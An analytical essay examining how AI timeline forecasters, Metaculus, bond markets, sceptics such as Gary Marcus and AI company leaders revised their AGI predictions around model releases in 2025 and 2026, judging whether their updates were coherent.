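At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought METR's time horizon might reach 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was just over 2 hours. On Redwood Research's blog, he estimated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. AI was therefore improving faster than before, but he still lowered his forecast because he had taken the possibility of much faster progress seriously. He based this change on the whole year's results, not on GPT-5 alone.

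He also estimated that a date before 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which meant that the length of tasks it could complete had to double every 96 days. He expected doublings every 170 days and gave the faster pace about a 25% chance.

His estimate for the start of 2033 fell much less, from 50% to 45%. He took 10 points away from the years before 2029 and moved five to the next four years and five to later dates. He thought steady progress was a reason to trust the trend for longer, which made automation by 2033 more likely, but that the lack of unusually fast progress outweighed this.

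A fall this large is coherent only if he had expected to raise his estimate by enough after a faster year. If he had given a very fast 2025 a 25% chance, and knew that any slower year would lower his estimate to 15%, a very fast year should have raised it to 55%, since the probability-weighted average has to equal his starting estimate (0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%). He did not publish in advance what his estimate would be after a very fast year, so nobody can check whether his update was coherent.

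Several things raised his estimate in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations. He did not think this meant much on its own, because some models are bound to be large jumps, but then Claude Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too. He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. And he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026.

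The clearest mistake he admits to is about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. An AI system can write its own tests for such a task and keep trying until it passes them, so a single error seldom ruins the work.

Greenblatt also lists evidence from the same months for slower progress. The models often showed poor judgement, and their judgement was improving more slowly than their other abilities. They also did "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research projects. He calls his guesses unstable and says he had moved moderately towards later dates in the previous week just by thinking more, so the difference between 25% and 26% is not meaningful.

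### The AI Futures forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have a longer record of forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that they report in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

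| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Much of forecasters' shift to later dates during 2025 had causes other than disappointing models. Lifland's two-year move in July came before GPT-5. He attributes it to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. His next two-year move came from the early results of a new forecasting model. Kokotajlo announced his August date after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly endorsed, so their changes are not independent evidence.

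AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the new model, says that better modelling changed the group's views more than new evidence about AI did. With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a "superhuman coder" about five years later than the old one had. The group divides the delay roughly like this:

| Reason | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
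| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| A shortage of computing power for experiments limits research | 1 year |
| Revised estimates of other quantities | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the five-year delay, about an eighth, came from a measured shortfall in AI models' performance, as time horizons at 80% success grew more slowly. Projections of computing power and staff may also reflect news, but they are not test results. The calculation left out Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success.

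Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's. He had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than the old model's December 2028, because he suspected the model contained mistakes he had not found. The model did contain mistakes, including a failure to account for diminishing returns to research.

Newspapers made the change look even larger. AI Futures Project complains that The Guardian and others compared 2027, the year the group had once thought most likely, with a later median or with the new model's output. A forecaster who thinks AGI might take many decades will have a median later than her most likely year, so comparing the two suggests a delay even if she has not changed her mind.

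In April 2026 the group reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. Its members now forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's new set of tasks, results from new models and a shorter doubling time for time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

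Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, which on a simple exponential trend would bring his forecast forward by six to nine months, perhaps half of his total change. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast through both the trend and the threshold. This is reasonable if the model proved more useful than its time horizon suggested, but a single good impression could also have influenced both judgements.

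He had said in advance what would change his mind. In December 2025 he thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow over the next year or two, and wrote that his timelines would shorten if the trends continued at the same pace. He would also treat AI revenue quadrupling in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and revenue only doubling as evidence for longer ones.

He also said that he had private information and expected to move towards somewhat shorter timelines within "a month or three". If he expected his probability of early AGI to rise on average, he should have raised it immediately. But his statement was coherent if he meant only that a small rise was more likely than a larger fall.

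### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, found within weeks that she had been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she recalls predicting on 14 January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about 5 hours. In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

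Her January forecast implied that horizons would double about every six months. At that pace, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to just over 40 hours by December. To reach 100 hours by then, horizons would have to double about every three and a half months. She had therefore changed her view of how fast AI was improving as well as how good it already was.

This is a large response to one model, especially since METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. She relies more on Opus 4.6 having solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks thought to take people more than 8 hours, and on projects such as the C compiler.

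Cotra did not make the same change to her other forecasts. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She began to doubt this figure when other forecasters told her it seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it felt about right to her again. She still thought full automation would need research judgement and creativity that AI lacked. If Opus 4.6 restored her confidence in the 10% figure, an ordinary model should have led her to lower it.

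### Metaculus and the passage of time

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects many more opinions. Its median date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026). On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032.

Some of the 2025 shift toward later forecasts would have happened without any bad news, because the median date drifts later as time passes without AGI. In the table, this drift is half a month per month if forecasters think AGI is equally likely at any time up to some final date, and a full month per month if they assume a constant rate of arrival.

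| Period | Change in the median | Drift from time alone | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 28 months later | 6–12 months later | 16–22 months later |
| January to July 2026 | 13 months earlier | 3–6 months later | 16–19 months earlier |
| Both together | 15 months later | 9–18 months later | Between 6 months later and 3 months earlier |

Forecasts would drift even more if forecasters were unsure of the rate. The passage of time alone could therefore explain the change in the Metaculus median over the whole period, although forecasters became more pessimistic and then more optimistic during it.

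80,000 Hours offers an explanation for the pessimism. People had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them better at messier work, such as organising an event, but by late 2025 the improvement was smaller than they had hoped. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened his own timelines, because such improvement had been one plausible route to very rapid progress. Analysts also came to believe that most of the gain from reasoning models came from longer thinking, which companies could not afford to keep extending at the same rate.

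In a February 2026 addition, 80,000 Hours judges that opinion had probably swung too far towards calm in 2025 and was probably swinging too far back. Anyone who thinks her own forecast has swung too far should already have moved it part of the way back. Despite the pessimism in 2025, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30 billion that year, while forecasters who expected fast AI progress had predicted $16 billion.

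### What the forecasting records can test

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community all moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that such forecasters raise their estimates of AI progress after impressive releases and never lower them. It is much weaker evidence that they gave impressive and disappointing news equal weight.

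If the disappointments of 2025 should have lowered Greenblatt's estimate to 15%, and he had updated only half as much as he should have in log odds, he would have moved to about 20%. An outsider could not have told which figure was right, because that depends on how probable such a year was under each of his hypotheses, and he never published those probabilities.

The records also contain little independent information. They cover one slow period and one fast one, and all the forecasters were watching the same AI models. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a forecasting model, and Cotra and Greenblatt discuss timelines with other forecasters. An outsider also cannot apply the test for excess movement, because nobody yet knows the answer to any of the long-range questions.

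Forecasters also choose when to publish. Someone who publishes only when she has changed her mind will leave a record of large moves that omits the months when she saw nothing remarkable. AI Futures Project's tentative plan to update every quarter would reduce this problem. Metaculus has a different problem, because its median can change when new people join, even if no existing forecaster has changed their mind.

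People who publish AI timelines are unusually interested in the subject, and many of them expected AGI early. Lifland once discounted such forecasts for this reason, but he now thinks his own 2021 median of 2060 was far too late. These forecasters' willingness to lower an estimate in public is little evidence about investors or officials who never state one.

### Bond yields around model releases

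Investors reveal some of their expectations through prices. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied the yields on US government bonds, which are the annual returns investors get for lending to the government. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

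Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In a simple economic model, yields should rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. They should also rise if investors fear that AI will kill everyone, because savings would then be worthless.

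Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was chance by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measuring how yields moved around them. They also sorted the releases by how the Metaculus median date for general AI changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives the probability of yield changes this large if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

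| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Metaculus median moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Metaculus median moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 |

Bond yields fell reliably around the encouraging AI releases and did not rise around the others. At first sight, the bond market seems to respond only to good news about AI progress.

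A simpler explanation is that several of the 13 releases may have merely met expectations, giving investors little to react to. Such a release could still count as bad news, because the 30 trading days around it last about six weeks, and a forecaster who learns nothing in that time should move her median later by three to six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi offer a related explanation, which is that even the disappointing releases may have been good news in other respects. They looked at another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Around the 13 disappointing releases, the forecast probability rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed flat, with an average gain of 0.5 percentage points. Around the other 17 releases, the average gain was 1.3 points. Most of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was above 95% from late 2023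 and had little room to rise.

Over the shorter window, ten-year bond yields tended to fall more when the Metaculus median had moved further towards the present, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Investors seem to have responded differently to better and worse news. But the correlation was only 0.15 over the longer window, which could easily be chance.

The extra yield that investors demand for lending to companies instead of the government rose significantly around the 13 dates of disappointing releases, although it had been falling over the period as a whole. Weak AI news may have made companies look riskier. However, Andrews and Farboodi examined many kinds of prices, so one such result could be a coincidence. The S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved as they did around random dates.

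The fall in government bond yields is also hard to interpret. In the simple model, it would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would total almost 1.5 points a year. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations. For instance, AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of what they gain, which would push yields down even if investors expected faster growth.

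Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the study to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of his results, yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. If so, yields are not a simple measure of how fast investors think AI is improving.

An earlier version of the study, by Andrews and Farboodi, covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. MIT Sloan's account of their work describes a Metaculus question about "weak" AGI, an easier milestone than the one in the 2026 version. The newer releases provide a partial check on the original finding. Yields fell around encouraging releases in 2025, as they had before, but the estimates are imprecise because each year has so few events. Dropping any one date from the full sample makes little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three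 makes the result statistically insignificant.

The study includes GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 but cannot isolate the response to either. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before GPT-4.5, and Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5. The study uses windows of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each release, so the windows in each pair overlap almost entirely. The method separates their effects only by assuming that releases of the same kind have the same effect, so it cannot show whether investors found GPT-5 disappointing.

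## Commentators and company leaders across several releases

Many of the people who shape public opinion about AI seldom publish probabilities, so nobody can calculate whether they updated by the right amount. Readers can still compare what these commentators said before and after several releases. They can check whether a commentator had said in advance what would change their mind, and whether unwelcome news changed their views. If the commentator explained the news away, readers can ask whether they would have accepted the same explanation from an opponent. The people below are famous and hold clear positions, so they are a poor guide to how commentators behave in general.

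### Gary Marcus before and after GPT-5

About two weeks before GPT-5 came out, Marcus published seven predictions about it. He expected it to be "a lot better than GPT-4", but also to make stupid errors, reason unreliably, state falsehoods fluently and fall short of AGI. At the end he revealed that he had copied almost every word from his Christmas Day 2022 essay about GPT-4, changing the model's name and trimming a few lines.

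Marcus's warnings largely came true, which is to his credit at a time when Altman was promising an expert in every subject. But they had also come true for GPT-4, which people widely saw as a radical advance, as Marcus noted, so they could come true however fast AI was improving. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that language models are near their limits. She gives the warnings a 97% chance of coming true if so, and a 90% chance if the models are still improving fast. Her estimate then rises only to 52% if the warnings come true, but falls to 23% if they don't.

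Two days after the launch, Marcus said he would have been impressed if users had gone a week without finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors and hallucinations". A model with hundreds of millions of users was almost certain to miss this standard, and he set it only after GPT-5 had missed it.

He did admit he was wrong to expect OpenAI to save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable, and he called this the prediction he "got most deeply wrong". But he also said GPT-5 confirmed his 2022 claim about hitting a wall, which he explained as real progress on some dimensions and none on others. By that definition, his claim could hold even if METR's time horizons kept doubling.

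### Marcus on Claude Code, Mythos and Astra

In December 2025, while programmers were discovering Claude Opus 4.5, Marcus told an audience that language models were not delivering the promised revolution and probably never would, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). By April 2026 he was much more impressed by Claude Code, the Anthropic software through which many of those programmers used the model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argued that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, combining a neural network with explicit rules. He pointed to the large set of if-then rules at its centre, which had 486 branch points.

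He had some grounds to call this a success, because his seventh prediction said AI would need explicit tools for reasoning and planning. However, programmers had been using Claude Code for months before Opus 4.5, and Wiblin recalls that the new model made them trust it with large projects. If the rules were the main cause, an older model running in the same software should have done almost as well.

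In August 2025, Marcus had rejected a similar argument from people defending GPT-5, who excused its bad images because it relied on an older image generator. He was unconvinced, partly because OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a complete system. He therefore blamed GPT-5 as a whole for the image generator's failure, although he later credited Claude Code's success to an attached part.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to METR's May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. He called Claude Code "a real advance" and Mythos very good at coding, but objected that METR's headline measure requires only 50% success and covers only software work. He then predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs an AI can do. This was a better kind of prediction because a score of 30% would have shown that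 he was wrong.

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". ARC Prize had found that Astra solved puzzles by writing compact symbolic notes on how each one worked, which Marcus called extraordinarily vindicating. The finding may also count against him, because he had written before GPT-5 that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit models of the world at their core. If Astra is an ordinary language model that learned to write such notes in training, he was right that they help, but they did not require the new design he expected. He acknowledged that outsiders did not know how Astra works and said his verdict was very tentative.

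Gary Marcus's clearest advance commitment is a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy head whom the *Financial Times* had quoted selectively. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. To break even on average, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning, while Marcus needs only 9%. The terms therefore show that Brundage was very confident but say little about Marcus's confidence. Early in 2025, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

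On launch day Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten tasks. Three days later he estimated that Astra might do one or two of them, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop a different definition of AGI and then switched to the list from the bet. The list was almost two years old, so he did not invent it in response to Astra. But Forrester also complains that several of the tasks go beyond AGI, which is fair because some of the criteria came from an essay about matching leading humans.

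Marcus's expectations have changed more than his tone suggests. 80,000 Hours cites policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that Marcus and Yann LeCun, another prominent sceptic, once thought AI that could replace a human worker was decades away and now say it is about ten years away.

### Andrej Karpathy's two months

Karpathy changed his assessment much faster. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," and compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin, who quotes both remarks, says Karpathy completely reversed his view.

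That is probably too strong, because the October remark was about agents in general and the December one was about programming, where agents had improved most. A person could believe that coding agents had become extraordinary and still think an AI able to do any office job was years away. The quoted remarks also don't include a test Karpathy had set in advance, or a new date to replace the decade.

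Even so, he said publicly that the tools had surprised him. He had been just as open in February 2025, when he published the poll that went against GPT-4.5, a model he liked.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth reacted similarly when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

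### Rob Wiblin's mistimed explanation

On 29 January 2026, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded an explanation of why forecasters had moved their AGI dates later. By February he had added an update because opinion had reversed, and in July he called the piece perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

In the January piece, Wiblin acknowledged that many people thought Opus 4.5 was solving the problem of unreliable agents. He replied that any improvement would come from training on agent tasks specifically, not from the general spread of reasoning ability that people had hoped for. He may have been right, but the agents still became useful. He also said he was not confident in his explanation, because companies had repeatedly found something new to scale when an older method ran out.

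In July he reviewed the year's evidence. He counted five developments as reasons to expect AGI sooner: useful agents, revenue, faster research at Anthropic, the jump in capability with Mythos, and cheaper long reasoning. He counted AI's continuing trouble with messy real-world work as a reason to expect AGI later. Progress on METR's time horizon was what he had expected, and he was unsure how to count an original mathematical result from OpenAI. Overall, he moved his forecast about a year earlier.

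| Full automation of AI research would be | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking | In 2027 | In 2026 |
| Imaginable | In 2028 | In 2027 |
| Plausible | In 2029 or 2030 | In 2028 |

Wiblin's five reasons overlap, since customers paid more partly because the agents had become useful, and Anthropic's own staff use those agents. Someone who counted them as separate evidence would update too much, though Wiblin's shift of one year does not suggest that he did.

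Wiblin also withdrew an argument that had supported his January view. He had thought AI was on course to become uneconomical because it needed ever longer to think. Redwood Research then found that, on METR's tasks, successful AI work still cost about 3% of what a person would charge. Wiblin accepted this but noted that it was one analysis of one benchmark.

Wiblin was just as willing to play down good news. With Mythos, Anthropic's models seemed to make six months of progress in three, but over the next two months they returned to their earlier pace. He concluded that the jump probably came from training a much larger model, and that similar jumps would follow only when companies made another such increase in size.

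Unlike most commentators, he said what would change his mind next. The company Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. If the café and shop became profitable and competed with businesses run by people, he would take it as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

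He said a sudden flash of insight in mathematics would change his forecast, but another result reached through methodical work would not change it much. By that standard, Claude's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should change his forecast only if he finds such an insight in it, however famous the problem is.

### Cal Newport's question

In his August 2025 newsletter, Newport asked whether AI would stop improving for a while and advised readers that they could safely ignore technology executives' grander claims for now. He did not name a result that would show he was wrong, but he complained that newer models had improved on benchmarks without "the large leaps in practical capabilities we once expected". A large leap in practical capabilities would therefore count against his view, and the agents of December 2025 were such a leap for programmers.

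In May 2026 he discussed METR's Mythos chart in *Is AI About to "Eat Everything"?*, an episode of his podcast AI Reality Check. He said the chart looked scary and created "a strong sense of digital ick", and praised Marcus for collecting the alarmed reactions to it. Those remarks are about other people's alarm, so they are weak evidence of whether his own view had changed. He had also only posed his August suggestion as a question, so it is hard to call him wrong.

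### Company leaders

Altman denied in November 2024 that there was any wall, and in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". He played down GPT-4.5, which was a disappointment when it came out the next month. But by August, after OpenAI had also released o3, he was comparing GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. When users complained about GPT-5, he blamed a broken router, which explained only some of the errors.

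Amodei gave his critics more to check. He had already said that a shortage of data could derail progress. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years, or by early 2028. He also predicted when AI would write 90% of code, and because he gave a date, people could see that the prediction was too early.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made vaguer claims as the models improved. In the spring of 2026 he said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch he said people might look back and decide that this was the model. A few days later he wrote that the AGI era was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's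 Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026), a claim that no test of Astra could refute.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared in March that AGI had been achieved. The interviewer had defined it as AI that could build a company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang pointed out that the company would not have to last. Jacobs (2026) notes in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO* that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September, Huang announced that AGI had arrived with Astra, a model he said OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia units. At least one of these claims must be wrong, because AGI could not have arrived with Astra if it had already been achieved in March.

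### Rewards for staying consistent

Both company leaders and sceptics have an interest in how AI progress is judged. Huang sells AI chips, and Altman and Amodei have needed investors to pay for them. After GPT-5 came out, some people online declared it "Gary Marcus Day", and Marcus asked readers of his verdict to subscribe. He has been making the same criticism of neural networks since 1998, so he has more at stake than subscriptions. Listeners would expect a sceptical view from the name of Newport's podcast.

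Wiblin's employer encourages people to work on the risks of AI, which gives him a reason to favour early dates. His January explanation of why the dates had moved later went against that interest.

This affects how much we can learn from their verdicts, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. Suppose a sceptic would call a weak model weak 95% of the time and a strong one weak 60% of the time. The sceptic's criticism would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favour of the model being weak, while praise would have a ratio of 8 in favour of it being strong. On figures like these, Marcus's remark that Astra seemed a genuine advance is much better evidence than his complaint that GPT-5 was underwhelming. By the same reasoning, company leaders are most informative when they admit that a model has fallen short.

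### Grading the predictions

A fair record of a commentator's predictions has to cover many of them, because anyone can pick out the best or worst one. *2025 in AI predictions* collects statements that named people made about that year and grades each one. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The compiler grades this as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Another person gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and none did.

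Grading the second forecast "false" is harsh, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. Forecasters are also more likely to be right when they predict that something dramatic will not happen within a year. Marcus predicted with high confidence that there would be no AGI in 2025. He was right and Musk was wrong, but many people who expected rapid progress would have made the same prediction.

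Self-grading also lets forecasters decide how to count the results that most challenge their views. Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, judged his main predictions for 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. The asterisk was reasonable, since the version OpenAI eventually released scored lower. But o3 was also the year's biggest surprise for anyone who thought progress had stalled, so most of what he could learn from his 2024 predictions depended on how he graded it.
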